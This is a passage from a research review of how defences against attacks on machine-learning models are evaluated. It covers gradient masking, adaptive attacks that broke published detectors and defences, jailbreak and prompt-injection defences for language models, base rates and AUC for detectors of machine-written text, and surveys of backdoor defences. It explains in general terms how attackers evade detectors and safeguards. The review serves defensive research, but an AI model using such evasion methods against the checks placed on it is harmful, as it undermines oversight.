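Researchers call this gradient masking, where the defence misleads gradient-based attacks without removing the errors that they look for. Even fine rounding can cause it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a rounding step with 255 levels that leaves a model's behaviour almost unchanged but makes the gradient zero nearly everywhere. The paper criticises CLEVER, a score meant to estimate, without relying on an attack, the smallest change that could fool a model. With the rounding step in place, the gradients CLEVER samples near the input are all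 zero, so it rates a fragile model as highly robust. "An estimate of a bound is not a bound," Goodfellow wrote. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that sampling many points probably overcomes masking confined to a small region, but acknowledges that layers such as rounding remain a concern.

Researchers had already misjudged a defence called defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reports that the method shrank gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$, and presents this as evidence that it makes networks less sensitive to altered inputs. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the softmax, the last step of a network, which turns scores into probabilities. Distillation makes the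 scores very large. If one score is 200 above another, the lower one gets a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, and the attacker's gradient can become zero too. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and fooled the network on 96.4% of pictures. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports new attacks that succeeded every time.

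An attacker can also avoid the masked gradients by training a substitute model, attacking that, and sending the resulting pictures to the real model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that this evades defensive distillation too.

### Ten detectors in 2017

As attempts to classify altered pictures correctly kept failing, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose this, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They considered an attacker who didn't know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but had to train her own copy.

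Six of the ten defences did significantly worse than their authors had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and used a strong published attack. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Two of the detectors, by Grosse and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, learned to recognise adversarial examples by training on them. On pictures of digits, they caught about 98% of the adversarial examples that the unaware attacker produced. The informed attacker evaded both detectors every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed against an unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, which neither team had made claims about, catching 70% of adversarial examples meant also flagging 40% of ordinary pictures.

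One detector runs the network 30 times, switching off different neurons at random each time, and flags a picture if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the method that had worked on earlier detectors, and it caught 60% of their pictures. They found that the quantity they were minimising varied too widely in scale for gradient descent to work well, so they searched instead for pictures that would fool many fixed versions of the randomised network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first attack, they would have credited the detector with a 60% detection rate against a fully informed attacker. They still judged it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they had not completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 it made the necessary alteration about five times larger, though still too small to see.

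### The ICLR 2018 defences

The following year Athalye and colleagues examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They studied all nine that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the threat model that each paper had set.

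Some of the results are below. The pictures and budgets differ, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
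| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Rescales and pads the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding works much like the rounding example. With ten levels, brightness values of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the gradient is of no use. Its designers knew this and built a special attack, under which the version with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy. They also tried adversarial examples made on a different model, and these lowered accuracy to 67%. An attack that didn't use the defended model did better than one with full access to it, so the 80% figure overstated the defence's robustness.

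To beat such defences, Athalye and colleagues ran the defended model as usual but replaced the step that broke the gradient with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. In the rounding example, this means calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding. The gradient at 0.43 is then 1 again, and one step of 0.05 raises the input to 0.48, which changes the answer to "dog". Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. This succeeded on every picture against random resizing, whose designers had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible".

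A weak attack can inflate a defence's reported accuracy, and training against it can also produce a worse model. Adversarial training, which runs an attack during training and teaches the model to classify the altered pictures correctly, was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not undermine the claims made for it, and without any encoding it kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding lowered this to 30% at the same budget. The combined model had trained against the special attack, which was weak, and had learned to resist little else.

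Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They estimated slopes by comparing the model's outputs at points some distance apart. In the rounding example, comparing the outputs at 0.38 and 0.48 reveals the rise that the gradient at 0.43 misses. Their attack also pushed PixelDefend below 10% and made little difference to adversarial training. Because the two teams used different methods, a peculiarity of either attack is unlikely to explain the agreement.

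### Thirteen defences in 2020

Testing habits improved quickly after that, helped by advice such as the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that their authors had tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether these better-tested defences were robust.

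They chose thirteen from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and published the results for every one they had chosen. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, by the count in Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen and substantially reduced the accuracy that the authors had claimed. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. In the following examples, all on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness scale:

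| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Too few steps, and no attack that estimates slopes over a distance |
| Error correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic that spoiled the gradient |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradient at each step |
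| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Did not average over the defence's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Wasted part of the budget on detectors that didn't matter |

The mixup result is worse than it looks, since the same model without the defence scored 42.5%.

The paper on error correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square by setting all its pixels to 0.5. A classifier can give that square only one label, so its accuracy can't exceed 10% on a task with ten equally common classes. The reported figure should therefore have been a warning that the attack was too weak, but the paper presented the curve containing it as evidence that the defence did not depend on gradient masking.

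Asymmetrical adversarial training is a harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks. It has one detector for each class, and an attacker has to fool only the detector for whichever wrong class the model predicts. The designers' adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors together, which used up the perturbation budget on detectors it did not need to fool. Few reviewers would have noticed that the attack was much weaker than the strongest available, because it was sensible and took account of the defence.

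Carlini was most worried that defences kept failing through gradient masking even after their authors had argued at length that they were free of it. The joint paper's findings are more mixed. It traces several of the failures to testing with too few attack steps or a badly chosen goal, and it finds no sign of masking in asymmetrical adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still reported masking, which two existing tests would have revealed.

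### Static test sets for language models

Language models brought new attacks to defend against. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its developers have forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's interests.

Against image models, a cheap program that followed the gradient was a better attacker than any human. This is harder with text, because there is nothing halfway between two words and a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and hard to tune. One widely used program takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people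 regularly do better by trial and error, but hiring them also costs money.

Many researchers therefore turned to static test sets, which are fixed collections of known attacks. These are easy to use and let everyone run the same test, but the attacks worked against some earlier model, and nobody chose them with the new defence in mind. This is like testing a spam filter only on last year's spam. The upper bound still holds, but $\mathcal{A}$ now contains only attacks that the defence's designers could have read beforehand.

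Other researchers did run an automated attack, but usually a generic one from earlier work, with little computing power and no changes to suit the defence. Nasr and colleagues call this practice "strictly *worse*" than the field's practice a decade earlier, because researchers had spent those years learning why defences must be tested with adaptive attacks, and most who built language-model defences then stopped using them.

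"Strictly worse" is a little strong as a historical claim. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, hardly anyone was testing defences adaptively in 2017 either, and some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke that year had been tested only against weak generic attacks. The comparison with 2020, when nearly every author at least tried an adaptive attack, is much more damaging. A static set is also, in one sense, worse than even a weak attack on an image classifier, because the weak attack at least computes a new alteration for the model being tested.

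Nasr and colleagues then attacked twelve recent defences, using ample resources and adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They tested each defence in roughly the same way as its original paper, so the success rates can't be used to rank the twelve. The rates also don't measure how many attackers would go to that much trouble.

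### Selected defences and surviving ideas

"Thirteen out of thirteen" and "twelve out of twelve" are not the failure rate of all defences, because Tramèr and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues picked defences for variety. The 2018 study comes closest to a full count, but it covers only one type of claim at one conference. Carlini estimated that each big conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred submissions about defences, so thirteen is a small share. However, the chosen papers had passed peer review, and he says that many submissions with obvious flaws never do, so the average defence is probably no better than the ones in these studies.

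Carlini also helped to write all four of the main re-evaluations, so they are not independent of one another. But their results are easy to check, because anyone can rerun a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind the thirteen defences. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Another team had independently published a very similar attack on one of the thirteen.

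A successful attack refutes the claim made for a defence under a particular threat model, but the idea behind the defence may still have value. Tramèr and colleagues expressly decline to say otherwise. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels, fills them back in, and trains a classifier on the repaired pictures. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the repair step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, at a budget where ordinary networks drop to about zero. Training on damaged pictures seems to have made the classifier slightly robust, though much less than the ME-Net paper claimed.

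A defence can also fail under one threat model and be useful under another. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of high-level guided denoising from 75% to zero when the attacker had full access to the model, but they also list it among the real advances against attackers without access. A firm might reasonably use it if its model stays private and attackers can't learn enough about the model by querying it.

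## Reported numbers that hide a detector's failures

Testing a defence against a weak attack gives it too high a score. But even a correct score can mislead if the test set contains a different mix of cases from the one the detector will meet, or if the score averages over settings nobody would use.

### Base rates

A test set often contains about as many guilty cases as innocent ones, as MNTD's did. In use the guilty are usually a small minority, and their share of all the cases examined is the base rate. If $\pi$ is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged cases that are guilty:

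$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The top of the fraction counts the guilty cases the detector flags, and the bottom counts everything it flags.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the rule to programs that monitor a computer system's logs for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that correctly classifies 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of those test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

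Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions in that time. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion. Even a program that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, although nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

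He compared this requirement with published test results and found that several systems had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. If there is one malicious case for every 100 benign ones, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

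### What evasion does to a flag

Suppose a university checks 10,000 documents, of which 5% are machine-written. Its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Then the people submitting machine-written text learn to disguise it, until the detector catches only 10%.

| | Before they adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written documents flagged | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
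| Human-written documents flagged | 95 of 9,500 | 95 of 9,500 |
| Flags that are right | 450 of 545 (83%) | 50 of 145 (34%) |
| Unflagged documents that are machine-written | 50 of 9,455 (0.5%) | 450 of 9,855 (4.6%) |
| Documents labelled correctly | 98.55% | 94.55% |

On a balanced test set the original detector would have looked better still, with 99% of its flags right.

The detector flags the same 95 innocent writers in both columns, and its false positive rate is still 1%. But evasion means that fewer guilty writers are flagged, so an official who treats every flag as proof goes from being wrong about one accused person in six to being wrong about two in three. A paper that measures the false positive rate carefully but skips the adaptive attack therefore leaves out information that innocent people also need.

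The official would have trouble noticing, because he doesn't know who is guilty. He sees only that the number of flags has dropped from 545 to 145, which he could easily take as a sign that fewer people are cheating. He also learns almost nothing from the lack of a flag, since 4.6% of unflagged documents are machine-written, compared with 5% of all documents.

This may seem to contradict Axelsson, who concluded that the false positive rate dominates and that even quite a large difference in the detection rate matters little. In his office network, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Bayes' rule is easier to read here in terms of odds:

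$$\frac{\text{guilty flagged}}{\text{innocent flagged}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The odds that an alarm is real depend equally on the detection rate and the false positive rate. In the university's case, the fall in the detection rate from 90% to 10% cuts those odds to a ninth, as a ninefold rise in the false positive rate would. Axelsson's conclusion holds because detection rates between 50% and 100% can change the odds by at most a factor of two, while the false positive rates he compared differed by factors of hundreds. It stops holding once an attacker can push the detection rate close to zero. If only 10% of intrusions in his network set off the alarm, 17% of alarms would be real.

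Axelsson reviewed tests done for DARPA, a US defence research agency. Several systems' detection rates fell sharply on attacks they had not seen before, but their false positive rates did not rise to match. He suspected the false positive rates held steady only because the testers had changed the attacks and left the ordinary traffic as it was. In real use the ordinary traffic changes too, so both rates might get worse.

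### Overall accuracy

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a detector labels correctly, is the easiest figure to report and hides most of this. In the university example, it drops by only four percentage points and ends up below the 95% the university could get by switching the detector off and treating every document as human-written.

Arp and colleagues found a similar effect in Drebin, a real detector of malicious Android apps. They first tested it on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app shops. Then they replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 that also came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the true positive rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the detector missed about 154 malicious apps instead of 36. For a second detector, accuracy fell from 97% to 95% and the true positive rate from 88% to 73%.

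The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless. The detector had partly learned to recognise the app store an app came from, which a reader who looked only at accuracy would have missed. Nobody was trying to evade the detector, so this is a non-robust case like those of the backdoor detectors.

### AUC without a usable threshold

An AUC does not depend on the base rate, and this is one reason researchers like it. The AUC equals the average of the true positive rate over every possible false positive rate $u$:

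$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

The area under a detector's ROC curve has a maximum of 1. False positive rates up to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to this area, while rates above 50%, which are too high for practical use, can contribute up to 0.5.

In a test with 100 human-written texts, two might have an odd style and score higher than every machine-written text, while the other 98 score lower than all of them. The AUC would be 0.98, which most readers would call excellent. Yet any threshold that flags at most one human text would catch no machine-written text. If 2% of the university's 9,500 human writers had the same odd style, the 190 highest-scoring documents would all belong to innocent people.

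A similar problem has occurred in membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Like a detector, the attack gives each example a score and compares it with a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports a simple attack on a CIFAR-10 model that was right 60% of the time on a balanced test set. Among the 1% of pictures that it rated most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was zero. Its overall accuracy was well above chance because it was good at recognising pictures that had not been in the training data. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes two later attacks with AUCs of about 0.81, one of which fails at low false positive rates.

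Averages can also hide a strength. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) compares two imaginary detectors. The first recognises 1% of machine-written texts perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, while the second is right 50.5% of the time on every text. They have the same average accuracy, but only the first can identify any text with confidence.

Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters for detectors of machine-written text. They ran seven detectors on material that the detectors' developers had not used. It covered seven tasks, such as answering questions and writing reviews, and included text from four language models. The first three columns below show their results for five of the detectors. The last column applies Bayes' rule, assuming 5% of documents are machine-written.

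| Detector | AUC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 58% | 75% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.84 | 49% | 72% |
| LogRank | 0.78 | 9% | 32% |
| Wild | 0.68 | 11% | 37% |
| RADAR | 0.60 | 5% | 21% |

Tufts and colleagues found that a detector's AUC tracks its true positive rate best at false positive rates of 40% to 60%. The correlation is weaker, though still present, at the low rates that matter for accusing people. Fast-DetectGPT and LogRank differ by only 0.06 in AUC, but one catches more than five times as much machine-written text as the other. Wild has a much lower AUC than LogRank but catches slightly more. On one task, a detector with an AUC of 0.89 caught less than 20% of the machine-written text.

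The true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate is a better figure to report than an AUC, which doesn't provide the two rates that Bayes' rule requires. With both rates, a buyer who knows roughly how common the guilty are can estimate what share of flags will be right.

Some papers now report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), which introduced the first detector in the table, uses a false positive rate of 0.01% and notes that the AUC is often uncorrelated with the true positive rate once the false positive rate is below 1%. *AEyeDE* (2026) uses 1%, on the grounds that wrongly accusing a human writer is unacceptable in academic or forensic use. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) still has AUC as its main measure but adds the true positive rate at 5%. That would be far too high for the university, because even a detector that caught 90%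 of machine-written text would flag more innocent writers (475) than guilty ones (450).

### What a fixed false positive rate leaves out

Very low false positive rates take a lot of data to measure. Tufts and colleagues used 500 human-written texts for each task, so a rate of 1% means only five false positives. Graham distrusted his spam filter's score because it was based on the same number of errors. At a rate of 0.01%, a tester needs 10,000 human-written texts to expect one false positive.

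To find the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, researchers normally set the threshold so that it flags 1% of the innocent cases in the test. The same threshold may flag a different share of a user's innocent cases, as it did with MNTD. Users can't simply pick a round number either, because the same threshold can give very different false positive rates on different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates from RAID, a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0% for Binoculars, 23% for Fast-DetectGPT and 96% for LLMDet. Researchers who want others to use their detector should fix the threshold on one set of data and report the true and false positive rates on another.

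The figure also omits the base rate, so readers have to supply it. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) criticises this omission in work on membership inference, where the training data is usually a small part of the population an attacker would search.

A reported detection figure is only as informative as the attack used to test the detector. When Tufts and colleagues asked the language models to sound as human as possible, detection hardly changed, and where it did, the text usually became slightly easier to catch. When they had the models polish answers that people had written, the better detectors caught noticeably less. Whether polished human writing should count as machine-written is debatable. Neither method requires knowledge of the detector, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well all five detectors would do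 against someone who has studied them.

### A check on detectors of adversarial examples

Readers have also had little to compare the scores of adversarial-example detectors with. Reviewers will be suspicious of a classifier claimed to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget where the best so far has managed 79%. They are less suspicious of a detector claimed to reach 90% at twice that budget, because many researchers think detection is easier. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two claims are equivalent, apart from the computing time involved.

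In his proof, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a picture at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or refuses. Refusing the original counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by refusing everything. The theorem states that if a detector fails on a share $\beta$ of pictures at distance $\epsilon$, one can build a classifier that always answers and that fails on at most $\beta$ of them at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier works like this:

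1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives to that one.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

To see why this works, take an original picture $x$ on which the detector is robust, and let the attacker change it into $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector gives $\hat{x}$ a label, the label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it refuses, the search is bound to find something, since $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search might find another picture $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

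$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, a receiver who gets 001 knows that at least one bit was flipped. She can detect up to two flipped bits in a group of three but correct only one.

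He then worked out what 14 published detectors implied. When a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted them all from 100%. One detector for CIFAR-10, by Raghuram and colleagues, labelled 95% of ordinary pictures correctly, and it missed at most 19% of attacks while flagging at most 20% of ordinary pictures. Its robust accuracy was therefore at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56%. That implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at half the budget, where the best known classifier had 10%. Raghuram and colleagues had used an adaptive attack, but evidently a weak one. (He had to leave out papers that reported only an AUC, because it gives no useful bound.)

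For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier beat the best one known. Some gaps were large, such as 75% against 30% for a detector by Miller and colleagues, and others were small, such as 7% against 5%. None of the papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr thinks it much more likely that the detection numbers were too high than that the researchers had made such a breakthrough without noticing, mainly because most of the teams had tested only fixed attacks and concluded that their detectors would stop all attacks. Other researchers had already broken several of the detectors, including the one by Grosse and colleagues.

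Some of the old claims still look too good, even though classifiers have improved since then. In 2018 Lee and colleagues claimed the equivalent of 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8% of the brightness scale. That implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy against changes of up to about 4%. The robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) charts have a robust accuracy of 27% to 64% on an easier test, with changes of up to about 3%.

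### What the reduction cannot prove

The argument can make a claim look implausible but can't refute it, because the classifier it builds is too slow to use. Nobody knows an efficient way to search all the pictures near a given one for a picture that a neural network accepts. Someone could therefore accept a detector's score and reply that slow classifiers may well be far more robust than fast ones. Tramèr answers that robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures, but accuracy falls on new ones. He presents this as evidence and admits that the question is open.

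Defences with a mathematical guarantee offer some support for the theorem, since a weak attack cannot inflate their scores. One such classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at a given attack budget, and a separately developed detector has 37% at twice that budget, which is close to what the theorem implies.

The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to sticker-like patches as usually measured, by the number of adjoining pixels they cover. The theorem concerns only detectors that protect a classifier from small changes to its input, so it cannot help judge detectors of backdoors or machine-written text.

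Tramèr's result also assumes that the model stays fixed after training. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption and let the defence both learn from the unlabelled test pictures, altered or not, and refuse to answer. They report 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from a previous best of 66.6%, so refusing may help more in that setting than Tramèr's result suggests. However, their figure counts refusals of altered pictures as successes, which tilts the comparison in their favour.

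Tramèr's own measure is lenient in the same way, because it does not penalise a detector for rejecting an image with barely visible noise. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a penalty for rejection that depends on how much the image was changed. Some detectors would score lower under such a measure than they do in Tramèr's comparison.

Passing the check also doesn't show that a detector works. The claims for the two detectors that passed implied 66% and 30%, compared with 79% and 55% for the best classifiers. Those numbers were low enough to be believable, but a stronger attack might still have reduced either one to zero.

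## How often papers leave the test out

The researchers who broke those defences mostly picked them for their influence or variety, so their results don't show how common weak testing is. Finding that out requires reading many papers and recording what each one tested, as Gorka Abad and colleagues did for 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 in *SoK*, their 2025 review of backdoor defences.

### Adaptive attacks

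Abad and colleagues collected every backdoor-defence paper from five leading AI conferences and four leading security conferences, and added two well-known defences from elsewhere. They recorded the data, models and attacks used in each paper, and whether its authors had tested against an adaptive attacker. Authors considered such an attacker in about 58% of the papers, roughly 55% at the AI conferences and 67% at the security conferences. That leaves about 77 papers in which they did not.

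All but seven of the 181 conference papers appeared in 2021 or later. By then, researchers working on adversarial examples had spent years urging one another to test adaptively.

The 58% figure is hard to reconcile with the review's introduction, which says that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers". It is more trustworthy than that remark because it comes from the spreadsheet, but its meaning is a little unclear. Abad and colleagues write that the papers "consider" an adaptive attacker, which a paper can do without running an attack. If the 58% includes such papers, the share that ran an attack is lower.

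They recorded individual parts of each threat model, such as whether the defender has clean data, can see the model's weights, or knows the size of the trigger. They did not mark whether each paper stated a threat model. Many of the defences need clean training data, which users of downloaded models usually lack.

*A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on detecting cache attacks and counted mentions and tests separately. The cache is a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data, and running programs share it. A spying program can time how long certain data takes to load, infer what another program has just used, and gradually reconstruct a secret such as an encryption key. Processors have built-in counters for events such as failed cache look-ups. The surveyed detectors read these counters and flag a program whose counts look suspicious, using either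 a fixed threshold or a trained classifier.

Kosasih rated each of the 48 papers on a three-level scale for four criteria, one of them the threat model. On that criterion, 26 papers did not mention that an attacker might try to avoid detection, 14 mentioned it but did not test it, and eight tested at least one modified attack, however simple. So 46% of the papers at least mentioned evasion, but only 17% tested it.

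To see whether the omission mattered, Kosasih tried to obtain the detectors. Two were online. For the other 46 papers, Kosasih received 21 replies and 13 sets of code, but only two programs worked. Kosasih added a third, similar detector and ran all three against standard versions of the Spectre and Flush+Reload attacks. Kosasih then hid the same attacks inside a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software), so that the attack code ran only now and then.

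| Share of runs flagged | Standard Spectre | Standard Flush+Reload | Either attack, hidden | Compiler with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer's detector | 73% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer's detector | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Kosasih's detector | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Depoix and Altmeyer's detector flagged the compiler every time, with or without an attack inside, so its 100% detection rate on hidden attacks does not show that it can recognise them. After retraining on the hidden attacks, Kosasih's detector also flagged the harmless compiler every time. Hiding the attack did little to hinder it. Even the least cautious version of Flush+Reload went unnoticed and collected enough data to recover the encryption key in under six minutes.

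Two working programs are a small sample from 48 papers, and the survey's accuracy criterion is questionable. A paper earned a full circle for accuracy only if it reported no false positives, which penalises researchers who tested enough harmless programs to find a few false positives.

Arp and colleagues, who retested the Android malware detector Drebin, also reviewed 30 papers that apply machine learning to security problems, looking for ten common pitfalls. They chose the papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences to cover a range of topics. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. Where doubt remained, they decided in the authors' favour. The reviewers agreed well before discussing their verdicts (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

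One of the ten pitfalls is an unsuitable threat model, which here means that the researchers did not consider attacks on the learning system itself. It was at least partly present in more than half of the papers. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the study, reports that it was fully present in five papers, or 17%. In the other affected papers, the researchers had dealt with part of the problem.

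### Other data and other models

Trying a defence on another dataset takes no skill at attacking, but many authors did little of this either. Most of the papers reviewed in *SoK* used three datasets and one to three types of model, usually including a member of the ResNet family of image networks. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, the small standard sets of digits and photographs. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (*SoK* says in its conclusion that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, which can hardly be right if most papers used three datasets.) The five attacks that authors tried most often all date from 2021 or earlier.

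Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences to see how much these choices matter. They combined three datasets, four network designs, five published attacks and several poisoning rates. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

A useful backdoor defence has to lower the attack success rate without ruining the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. On MNIST, two defences, NAD and PDB, did this, with attack success rates below 20% and accuracy above 90%. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift did, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and accuracy between 66% and 80%. The other defences either left the backdoor working or pushed accuracy towards zero.

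But models trained with Metasift on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, classified only about 12% of ordinary pictures correctly, even when nobody had planted a backdoor. Readers would want to install Metasift if a paper reported only the ImageNet results, but would reject it if the paper reported only the CIFAR-100 results.

Results can be unstable even on a single dataset. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times with the same settings, and the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. An author who ran the experiment only once could have reported a good or poor result by luck.

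The researchers left every defence on its default settings and admit that this probably made several look worse than they are. They also tested all the defences with the same published attacks instead of designing a new one for each. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about cases where a defence is not robust.

Arp and colleagues describe a related pitfall, the lab-only evaluation, in which authors test a system only under laboratory conditions and don't discuss its practical limits. It was fully present in 47% of the 30 papers they reviewed. They sent their findings to 135 of the papers' authors and got 49 replies, covering 13 of the papers. Of those who replied, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluations are frequent in security papers. Authors who accepted the criticism may have been more willing to reply, but such broad agreement is still striking.

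Security papers outside machine learning have similar problems. In *Benchmarking Flaws Undermine Security Research*, Van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues checked 50 papers from 2010 and 2015 on defences for ordinary computer systems. They concentrated on how much a defence slows the computer down, because they thought security was much harder to measure without bias. Two readers checked each paper against a list of 22 flaws, and only one paper had none. Of the 1,100 combinations of paper and flaw, 851 applied, and in 256 of these (30%) the paper either had the flaw or gave too little detail to rule it out.

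The two most common flaws were failing to show how much the measurements varied (80% of the papers to which this applied) and leaving out parts of a standard set of tests without a good reason (69%). Neither flaw involves adaptive attackers, and a reviewer needs no expertise in attacks to notice them. Yet these papers had all passed review at leading conferences.

### Language models and machine-written text

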